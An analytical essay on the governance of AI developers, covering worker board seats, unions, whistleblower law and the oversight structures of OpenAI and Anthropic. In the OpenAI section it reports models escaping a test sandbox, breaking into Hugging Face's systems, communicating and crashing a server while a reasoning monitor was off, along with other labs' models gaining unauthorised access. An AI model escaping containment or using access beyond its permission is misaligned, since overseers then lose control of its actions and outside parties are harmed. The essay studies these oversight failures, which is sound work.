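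If lack of power explains the small effects, a bigger share of seats should have bigger effects. The evidence is thin but points that way. One study in the review found that workers at German companies where they elect half the directors earned 3.3 per cent less than workers at companies where they elect a third, but had better protection from layoffs in downturns. This looks like a bargain that took power to strike. Managers also view the arrangement less favourably when workers have more seats. Among German companies with a third of seats for workers, 57 per cent saw it as an advantage and 19 per cent as a disadvantage, compared with 34 and 38 per cent where workers had half the seats.

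Jäger, Noy and Schoefer offer two other explanations. The first is that European companies often consult their workers informally whether or not the law requires it, so a formal seat adds little. The second, which they call the most speculative, is that unions and labour law may already give workers most of what worker directors would ask for. American AI developers mostly lack strong unions and may also lack the habit of consulting workers. If either explanation is right, worker directors could change more at these companies than they did in Germany, for better or worse.

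I think the studies are fairly strong evidence that a few worker directors would not paralyse a developer or scare off its investors. They provide much less evidence about safety, because almost none of them measured danger to people outside the company, and the directors they studied could rarely have stopped a decision on their own.

### Outcomes closer to safety

The Finnish study by Harju and colleagues comes nearest to measuring physical safety. It found an effect very close to zero on spells of sickness absence. But Finnish law already required an elected health and safety representative at every workplace with ten or more employees, so the new representatives may have had little to add.

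Honest accounting is another rough proxy for safety, since managers willing to hide losses from the board might also hide bad test results. The accounting researchers Conny Overland and Niuosha Samani found that listed Swedish companies with employee directors tended to manipulate their reported earnings less than those without. But Swedish employees choose whether to claim their board seats, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of company where employees claim them.

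The best evidence that organised workers can prevent deaths comes from unions in American coal mines, not from board seats. In a 2013 study, the legal scholar Alison Morantz compared unionised and non-unionised underground mines between 1993 and 2010. Unionised mines had roughly 15 to 30 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 30 to 80 per cent fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because deaths are rare.

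Unionised mines also reported more injuries in total, even though they had fewer serious ones. Morantz attributes this to differences in how the two kinds of mine report injuries. A cut hand is easier to leave out of the records than a death, so serious injuries are the better guide to safety. Likewise, if an AI developer gave its staff more protection and its count of reported incidents then went up, that could well be an improvement.

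These figures don't prove that unions generally make mines safer, because mines don't unionise at random and earlier research found no such benefit in the 1970s and 1980s. Individual disasters don't settle the question either. An explosion at the non-union Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in 2010, but explosions at a unionised mine in Alabama killed 13 in 2001.

If the effect is real, it is probably because the union gave miners practical means to act on safety problems, and Finnish worker representatives had nothing comparable. Federal law lets a miners' representative accompany the government inspector and request an inspection. Non-union miners can appoint a representative too, but they have no organisation to do it for them or to support the person they choose. The union's main contract also let a mine's safety committee have workers withdrawn from an area it judged to be in imminent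 danger, without first having to outvote the owners.

### People who share the danger and people who share the profits

Miners have a strong reason to care about mine safety because they face the danger themselves. AI staff are in a different position, as some invented figures can illustrate.

Suppose a miner has a one in 1,000 chance of dying at work each year, and a safety measure would cut it by a third. If we value a life at $10 million, which is in the range American regulators use, the measure is worth more than $3,000 a year to that miner. Now suppose an engineer owns $5 million of shares in an AI developer, and a month's delay to a new model would cut their value by 2 per cent, or $100,000. Releasing the model without the delay would carry a one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills one person in 1,000. This adds one in 10 million to the engineer's own risk of death, and avoiding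 that is worth $1 at the same value per life. The expected number of deaths worldwide is about 800.

A purely selfish miner would therefore vote for safety, while a purely selfish engineer would vote for the release. The conflict shrinks as the danger grows. If the release carried a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody, the risk to the engineer's own life would matter to them about as much as the shares. Staff therefore have a selfish reason to object if they take extinction seriously, but very little if they expect a disaster to fall mostly on strangers.

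Elected worker representatives have to win votes, and employees tend to vote on workplace concerns, though many AI staff clearly worry about strangers too. When Harju and colleagues asked Finnish representatives about their goals, the top answers were good working conditions and avoiding layoffs. An AI developer's worker director might campaign on safety, or instead on the share price and against a delay that threatens jobs.

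### Banks with seats for almost everybody

The Spanish savings banks, or *cajas*, were close to the ideal of those who support public seats. Before the financial crisis they held around half of the country's banking business. They had no shareholders, and their governing assemblies included representatives of regional and local politicians, depositors, employees and founding bodies such as churches and charities. In the boom years many cajas lent recklessly to property developers. Most of the sector then disappeared through mergers, rescues and conversions into ordinary banks.

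The crowded boards don't explain why some cajas fared much better than others, because all of them had broadly the same groups on their boards. La Caixa came through in good shape. Caja Castilla-La Mancha, which a former member of parliament chaired, needed rescuing in 2009. CajaSur, where the Catholic clergy rather than a political party had control, needed rescuing in 2010.

Vicente Cuñat and Luis Garicano used these differences in a 2010 study of the people who ran the cajas. Cajas whose leaders had no banking experience, no postgraduate education or a background in politics lent more to property developers and ended up with more bad loans. Because every caja had many groups on its board, the study can't show whether having many groups did any harm. It does suggest that who runs a bank with such a board makes a big difference.

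The evidence from Germany's public banks is similar. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum (2009) collected the biographies of 592 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks. Board members at the state-owned banks had far less experience of finance and management than those at private banks. Banks whose boards knew less about finance lost more in the financial crisis. The presence of worker directors doesn't easily explain these differences, since large private banks such as Deutsche Bank had them too.

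With only 29 banks, it is hard to separate the effect of a board's ignorance from the other effects of state ownership. Many of the regional public banks had borrowed heavily before they lost their state guarantees in 2005, and then needed somewhere to invest the money. A more knowledgeable board might have invested it more safely, or might have made the same choices under the same pressure.

However, the number of groups with seats is probably connected to the competence of directors. Each group that gains a seat chooses who fills it, and may reward a loyal ally instead of picking someone who understands the business. A board with four such groups can have many points of view but no director who understands the company's finances.

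A fairly simple partial remedy would be to let each group keep its seats but choose only from people who pass a test of competence. Banking supervisors in the euro area already vet the directors of large banks for competence. At an AI developer, at least some of the public directors would need to understand a technical safety report well enough to notice what was missing from it. This requirement would leave fewer candidates, many of whom would have worked for a developer or would hope to.

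### What AI workers can do now

Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to elect any directors in their capacity as employees. AI workers have other kinds of influence, some of them considerable.

The most relevant legal protection is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. An employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. The threshold for catastrophe is high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The law also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a tester who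 finds that a model helps with biological weapons. A product engineer who finds the same thing by chance may have to rely on more general law.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, and must share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter. This is a modest version of what seems to have worked in Finland. Directors receive information that managers might prefer to keep from them, but the employees get no say in what happens next.

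In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect contractors as well as employees across the United States. British law protects any worker who reports a danger to anyone's health or safety through the proper channels, and overrides contracts that would prevent such reports.

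Contracts can still frighten people out of raising concerns. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agreement for researchers barred them for life from expressing negative opinions about the company. Staff warned that this could silence people who wanted to raise safety concerns, according to *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026). A lawyer might tell a worried researcher that the clause can't block a report to a regulator, but the researcher may be too afraid to ask.

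OpenAI went further and used its staff's shares as a threat. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that people leaving the company risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the policy after the story came out. The sums involved can be large. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in one sale. Shares can make staff more independent once they have sold enough to afford to quit, but until then staff have a good reason to keep quiet.

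Even a single resignation can have an effect. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind in October 2026 over its military contracts rather than speculative fears of an AI apocalypse, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Liguori made the lifetime clause public when leaving. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits this campaign with helping to force Google to change course on gagging former staff. The company said it would ease the terms for new hires, and by December it was looking at amending existing contracts too. There is no sign that the campaign changed the military contracts. A person can also resign only once, and afterwards no longer sees what the company is doing.

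A union lets staff repeatedly make collective threats like the one at OpenAI in 2023, without anyone having to leave. American tech workers have mostly stayed out of unions, partly because their jobs pay well and come with stock. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7 per cent of workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to unions, compared with about 10 per cent elsewhere.

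The most advanced attempt to win union recognition at a frontier developer is at DeepMind in London. It grew out of anger about military uses of the company's technology. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against a deal with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported in May that, of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted, 98 per cent had backed a bid for recognition. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

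After the talks went badly, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles such disputes, on 12 November 2026 to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a report in WIRED, quotes a union official who said management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google replied that it had acted in good faith throughout. By 1 December staff expected to vote soon. The London office had about 1,200 people, and the unions needed a simple majority of votes to win.

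Google has agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that these include its King's Cross offices in London.

Winning the ballot might not give staff much say over AI. The organisers want a right to refuse work on projects they consider unethical, especially those that would let armies automate killing. Management argues that the union could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. Management has a point, because the British procedure for compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays. Anything more would need the company's agreement. Staff could strike to get that agreement, but British law protects strikes only over matters such as working conditions and the allocation of work. A strike for a contractual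 right to refuse certain projects would probably have a stronger claim to that protection than a strike against a contract with a particular army.

An engineer's right to refuse a project would resemble miners' right to leave a dangerous part of a mine, except that the danger is to other people. Mining stops when miners leave a tunnel, but if one engineer refuses a project, the company can give it to another. The right would therefore stop a project only if enough people with scarce skills refused together.

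DeepMind's staff currently have scarce skills. Steinhorn reports that losing people is a major concern for the company and that it hasn't had layoffs in years. But some organisers want to unionise now because they expect the company to claim soon that AI can replace researchers too. If that claim is true, a threat to walk out will lose most of its force, and workers who still want a say over dangerous models will need a right that doesn't depend on how hard they are to replace.

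## OpenAI: a foundation, two attorneys general and investors

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a business, so no shareholder could vote the directors out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business but had no seat on the board. Within three days of the dismissal, it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, and the board reinstated Altman.

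The board had formal control, in Tirole's sense, and used it. But it also needed the staff to keep working and Microsoft to keep supplying computing power, and either could stop without the board's permission. Standing firm might not have made anyone safer, because if the staff had carried out their threat, the board would have governed an almost empty company while the same people built similar models for Microsoft's shareholders.

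The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous release. OpenAI reported in March 2024 that an outside law firm had traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. The staff also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. They would have much less reason to revolt over a month's delay to a model, which would leave them with their jobs, shares and chief executive.

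### What the settlement gave to whom

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a more ordinary company, with the nonprofit as a separate charity that no longer controlled it. Investors wanted the change, and SoftBank could reduce its promised investment if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and either could have gone to court to block the plan. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, and so can sue OpenAI on their behalf.

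The result was a compromise. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, according to Claims Journal (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, lists California's conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar ones. Some of the terms give someone power to steer the company, while others only set standards of conduct.

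| Term | Who can use it | What they can do without anyone else's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Special voting shares | The foundation's board | Appoint all the company's directors and remove any of them |
| Written approval | The foundation's board | Veto a sale of the company, a change to its mission and four other kinds of change |
| Safety and Security Committee | The committee, which belongs to the foundation's board | Require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds |
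| Agreement with California | California's attorney general | Take a breach to court |
| Notice, meetings and information | California's attorney general | Learn of major changes 21 days ahead and have experts review them at the foundation's expense, but not veto them |
| Mission-only rule on safety and security | Nobody | Nothing directly, because it is a duty of the directors |
| Annual report, independent majority, training for directors | Nobody | Nothing directly, because these are also duties |

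The settlement created few new powers over OpenAI. Before it, the nonprofit controlled everything the business did, and the safety committee could already halt releases. The attorneys general mostly stopped OpenAI from giving these powers away. California did gain a contract with specific terms, which it can enforce in court and which OpenAI can't end without the state's written consent.

The foundation is also not alone in being able to remove the company's directors. As Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, pointed out when the deal closed, shareholders can do so by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. The foundation held 26 per cent of the shares at the time. If it voted against a removal, and every share carried one vote, about 90 per cent of the other shares would have to vote in favour. That would be difficult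 to achieve, and the foundation would then choose the replacement. But a director who planned to block a very profitable model would know that investors could try to remove them.

### Thinking only of the mission

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally decide how to weigh profit against the public good. But on safety and security, the agreement forbids OpenAI's directors to consider shareholders' financial interests. On these issues they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity.

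This rule answers part of Jensen's objection that nobody can serve two aims without knowing how much of one to give up for the other, because it removes one of the aims on these questions. It also resembles the rule in the incentive models that each principal may reward only its own measure. In those models, however, some people care about speed and others about safety. At OpenAI, the same directors must consider revenue when they approve a budget and disregard it when they discuss a dangerous model.

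Whether the directors may consider revenue depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Suppose management wants to move computing power from safety testing to a popular product. If this is a safety decision, the directors must ignore the revenue, but if it is a budget decision, they may weigh it. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it distinguishes the two, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which reviewed the settlement's first year.

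The mission is also open to interpretation. A director could sincerely believe that releasing a model early would benefit humanity by speeding up medical research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the description of its mission in its latest tax filing. This probably doesn't change the directors' legal duty, since the agreement refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax forms. But it is a bad sign of what the organisation wants to emphasise.

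The foundation also has a financial reason to hurry. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1 per cent would cost it about $2 billion. By comparison, in March it had planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. The mission-only rule seems to forbid directors to consider such gains, because the foundation is itself a shareholder, but it is hard to check what a director considered.

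### Two requests for delay

The best public evidence that the safety committee uses its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed. On many other occasions, it had caused delays by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said there had been no pushback.

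This sworn testimony shows that the committee has some influence. It is hard to judge how much, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The testimony, as Not For Private Gain quotes it, also doesn't give dates for the two requests. The committee already had its powers in September 2024, so it may have made one or both requests before the settlement. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has only asked for delays that did OpenAI little harm.

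### Eleven directors and two boards

When the settlement took effect, Kolter was the only director of the foundation who didn't also sit on the company's board. The safety committee consists of part-time board members, so everyone on it except Kolter also had duties to the company. The settlement required OpenAI to have a second foundation-only director within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

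On 9 September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on making language models do what people intend. The appointment met the settlement's requirement. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment of the first year, calls it the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move after the outcry over OpenAI's safety practices. Christiano joined about seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems and about seven weeks before the deadline, so the timing doesn't show whether the disclosure or the deadline prompted his appointment.

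Christiano's expertise could matter more than the extra vote. A director who can tell a good test from a bad one makes it harder for management to mislead the board. But two foundation-only directors can't outvote the other nine. If the foundation's board considered removing the company's directors, nine of its 11 members would be judging a board they sit on.

The report card also lists directors' business ties. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. These ties don't prove that anyone made a bad decision. The settlement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's own board decide who qualifies, so directors with business ties help decide whether those ties compromise their independence.

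The foundation's board is therefore formally a separate principal, but most of the people who would have to give its orders would also receive them.

### A committee without visible staff

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The foundation had hired people to give away money, but in September 2026 it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified in Musk's lawsuit that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". In October, the foundation's home page likewise presented three grant programmes but no safety committee.

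Under the settlement, the company must give the foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. This protects the committee from a company that tries to withhold resources, but only if the foundation's directors ask for them.

Even then, staff on loan from the company might hesitate to criticise the managers they expect to return to. The committee would do better with a few testers hired and paid by the foundation, with access to the company's systems. The committee would then also rely less on management's briefings.

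The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness Team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, the safety committee lost one of its main sources of information in the month it most needed one.

### What the principals knew in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to isolate them during tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The incident makes it possible to compare what each of OpenAI's principals knew with what that principal did.

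Management had warnings. In May, some staff noticed agents communicating but did not understand the significance, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not have to stop. On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. The company fixed the fault and resumed the tests three days later. A system that monitors models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

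It is unclear whether the safety committee or the other directors knew any of this. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation, but not whether management had told it about the earlier warnings. The board's nine members were responsible for overseeing the company, and either they hadn't heard about the warnings or they had heard and didn't stop the tests. Neither is very reassuring, though they would be much more to blame if they had heard.

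The committee's best-known power may also have been unsuited to preventing this accident. Under the settlement, it can require safeguards "up to and including" halting a release, but these models were still being tested, and a veto over releases can't prevent an accident that happens before a release is proposed. The committee also oversees development, so it could probably have demanded better isolation, but only if it had known there was a problem. The supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues could specifically stop a company from letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment, but in this case the company would still have had to notice that the agents had escaped.

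The attorneys general had a right to meet senior executives every quarter and to receive timely information about OpenAI's operations. Nothing about those meetings is public, including whether they covered the risks of testing. A worried tester could also have gone to California's attorney general under the state's whistleblower protection, but staff who didn't understand what they were seeing had little to report.

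Anthropic and Meta, which don't have OpenAI's structure, also found that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. So it would be unfair to blame the incident on the foundation or the number of principals. A fairer criticism is that OpenAI had more overseers with a duty to consider safety than most companies, and there is no public sign that any of them helped prevent it.

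OpenAI responded by publishing a technical report and commissioning an independent one. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, connected the incident with early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level in the company's own classification of hacking abilities. OpenAI paused some training and testing, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. By November it was monitoring models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent more computing power. A company wouldn't use that much more computing power just for show, but it is unclear whether the safety committee required any of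 these steps or management chose them.

### One framework for two governments

OpenAI has two documents describing how it handles severe risks. The older Preparedness Framework is the company's own policy and was last updated in April 2025. OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to satisfy both California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

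OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a way to meet baseline legal requirements. Not For Private Gain calls the second framework a watered-down version of the first and lists several differences.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, according to Not For Private Gain |
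|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of danger | Stop further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testers | Work with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Internal safety advisers | Decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | No such role |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

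OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the stronger promises, but under SB 53 it risks penalties for breaking the newer document, not for breaking a promise that appears only in the older one. The July incident involved experimental models inside the company. If the critics have read the documents correctly, the framework that California can enforce mostly doesn't cover that part of OpenAI's work.

This is a predictable effect of making companies keep promises they write themselves. Suppose a company is 90 per cent sure it can test every internal model before its staff use it. It might announce this as a goal but leave it out of a document where each violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million. The problem would exist with only one government, and adding a second doesn't solve it unless at least one of them sets minimum standards itself.

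Using the same document for both governments still has advantages. The findings of Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that it would lower costs. California may also be able to enforce requirements that OpenAI includes in the document to satisfy the European code, even if SB 53 doesn't contain them. The arrangement could therefore hold OpenAI to the stricter standard on each point, as long as it doesn't write separate clauses for each government.

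The older framework doesn't mention the company's new structure or the safety committee's power to stop a deployment. It also doesn't specify what safeguards a model would need at a critical level. OpenAI therefore promised to update it before any model reached that level, but designated Astra as critical for hacking before doing so. To its credit, the company announced in August that it would rewrite the document, but safeguards for critical models are much less useful if OpenAI writes them after a model has already reached that level.

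Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that a company follows it. After OpenAI released its Astra models, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### What the attorneys general did next

States first reacted publicly in August, when 15 asked OpenAI to explain the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on 30 September. Delaware had also served one by early November, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and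 Anthropic in October.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

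OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company said it had been transparent and had worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California brought the case under its general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not under the 2025 agreement, perhaps partly because the agreement's terms are vague. It is easier to show that a company made a misleading statement than to show that a director was privately considering shareholders' interests. California could have used the same laws against a company that had never signed an agreement. Florida, which has no such agreement with OpenAI, had already sued the company in June over harm to consumers.

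The agreement's promise of information doesn't seem to have satisfied California either. The state had to issue subpoenas, and it complains that OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the right to regular meetings was little use once the state wanted details that might hurt the company in court. Bonta's power to sue was more useful, but it mattered only after the damage.

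The main threat to OpenAI is what a judge might order it to do. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled, and California also wants any profits from the alleged violations. An order to change how the company tests models could cost far more and do more for safety.

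The lawsuit names both the foundation and the company it is supposed to supervise, so they now have to defend themselves against the same complaint. If the safety committee found that managers had ignored warnings, publishing that finding could help California win its case against the foundation itself. But a foundation that can be held responsible for poor oversight also has a stronger reason to hire staff.

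Once the incident became public, overseers did little of the free-riding that the audit models predict. Several authorities investigated the same company, perhaps because an elected attorney general gets credit for leading such a case. The prospect of credit may do less to encourage the dull work of checking tests before anything has gone wrong.

Elections also give companies a way to influence who their principals are. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that a political group linked to the AI industry paid for advertisements in the Democratic primary for Delaware attorney general. Delaware later subpoenaed OpenAI, so there is no sign that the spending bought leniency. But the office is an obvious target because it supervises one of the world's most valuable companies, and a state election costs little compared with what the company is worth.

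It is harder to say whether OpenAI has tried to play its public principals against each other. In June it proposed federal rules that would override state law, and after the incident it urged California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. Those positions are in tension, but the company may have learned from the incident. Showing that it deliberately manipulated its principals would require evidence more like Fannie Mae's e-mails.

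### A missing report and a share listing

The company must publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. A year had passed by 28 October 2026, but no report seems to have appeared by early December. Without one, outsiders can check little. Not For Private Gain examined 20 commitments in September. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because it had no public evidence either way.

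The report would be especially useful to investors who are about to become principals of the company. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share listing in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). The foundation should generally be able to block the sale of new shares that carry a vote in director elections. If the foundation agreed to give up its sole right to appoint directors, California would get 21 days' notice and could go to court. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the safety committee's contract will also survive the listing.

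Investors could gain influence even if none of those rights changed. If new share sales reduced the foundation's stake from 26 to 15 per cent, removing a director against its wishes would require about 78 per cent of the other shares, down from about 90. A listed company's share price also reacts to a delay within minutes, and staff who own shares can see the change. The safety committee's next request for a delay may therefore meet more pushback than the two Kolter described.

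## Anthropic: a trust, founders, shareholders and the US government

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust to act for humanity in its affairs. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. No attorney general has this role, as Delaware's does at OpenAI, because no charity controls Anthropic. Since the company's shares began trading in November 2026, its seven founders have also held a narrow majority of the votes on most questions that go to shareholders.

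Anthropic published its plans for the listing on 26 October and added third-quarter figures on 2 November (Tsai, *Anthropic S-1*, 2026). On 18 November it priced the shares at $83, above the expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The main voting terms seem to be unchanged, since Stokel-Walker described the same ones on the day trading began.

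### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October, creates five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Any financial stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9 per cent of the vote between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of the vote | No |
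| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders decide together how to vote their special share, so any four of the seven can cast 50.1 per cent of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if fewer than four agree, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose 70 per cent of Class A votes support a proposal to publish every safety test. The proposal fails if four founders oppose it, but if the founders are deadlocked, the special share also splits 70 to 30 and the proposal passes.

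The special share lapses only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If three remained, two would be a majority and could outvote all other shareholders. The founders would keep this power even if they gave away almost all their ordinary shares.

People who bought shares in November got very little power over the company. Anthropic warned that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. They can still sell their shares, which lowers the price and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money.

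Delaware law also lets shareholders sue if the directors of a public benefit corporation fail to balance profit against the public purpose. At an unlisted company they need 2 per cent of the shares, which at Anthropic's listing price would be worth $30 billion. At a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. A few worried researchers could own that much, but so could a hedge fund that thinks the company spends too much on safety. A suit by either would probably be hard to win, because courts defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it.

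Amazon and Google own large non-voting stakes in Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon's stake may not exceed 12 per cent and that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Google can therefore influence Anthropic without a vote. If a delayed release made Anthropic miss a target, the company could lose funding as well as sales.

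Anthropic also needs computing power from suppliers, some of which are its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the listing at $131 billion. Microsoft showed at OpenAI in 2023 how much influence a supplier of computing power can have without a vote.

### Who has to agree

Before the listing, outside investors had their own seat on the seven-member board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes how ordinary shareholders elected two directors, holders of voting preferred shares elected one, and the trust elected four. With their special share, the founders now normally decide all three seats that the trust doesn't fill.

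| Decision | Before the listing | Since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Elect or remove the four trust-appointed directors | The trust alone | The trust alone |
| Elect the other three directors | Ordinary shareholders (two), preferred shareholders (one) | The founders, if most of them agree |
| Stop a release | Management, or a majority of the board | Management, or a majority of the board |
| Dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the board | A majority of the board |
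| Overrule or end the trust | A large enough majority of investors | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |

Going public therefore gave Anthropic many more owners but took power away from outside investors as a group. That is probably good for safety, as long as the founders and trustees care more about safety than those investors did.

If Anthropic's testers found a biological weapons risk four days before a release, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could postpone it without asking anyone. If he wanted to go ahead, it is unclear whether he would need the board's approval. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus didn't seem to contain any explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board. The release would then go ahead unless enough directors heard about the finding and acted.

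The trustees couldn't stop it themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies them authority over strategy and daily management. They can give advice and replace directors who ignore it. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but this is true only if its directors stop them. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release on its own authority.

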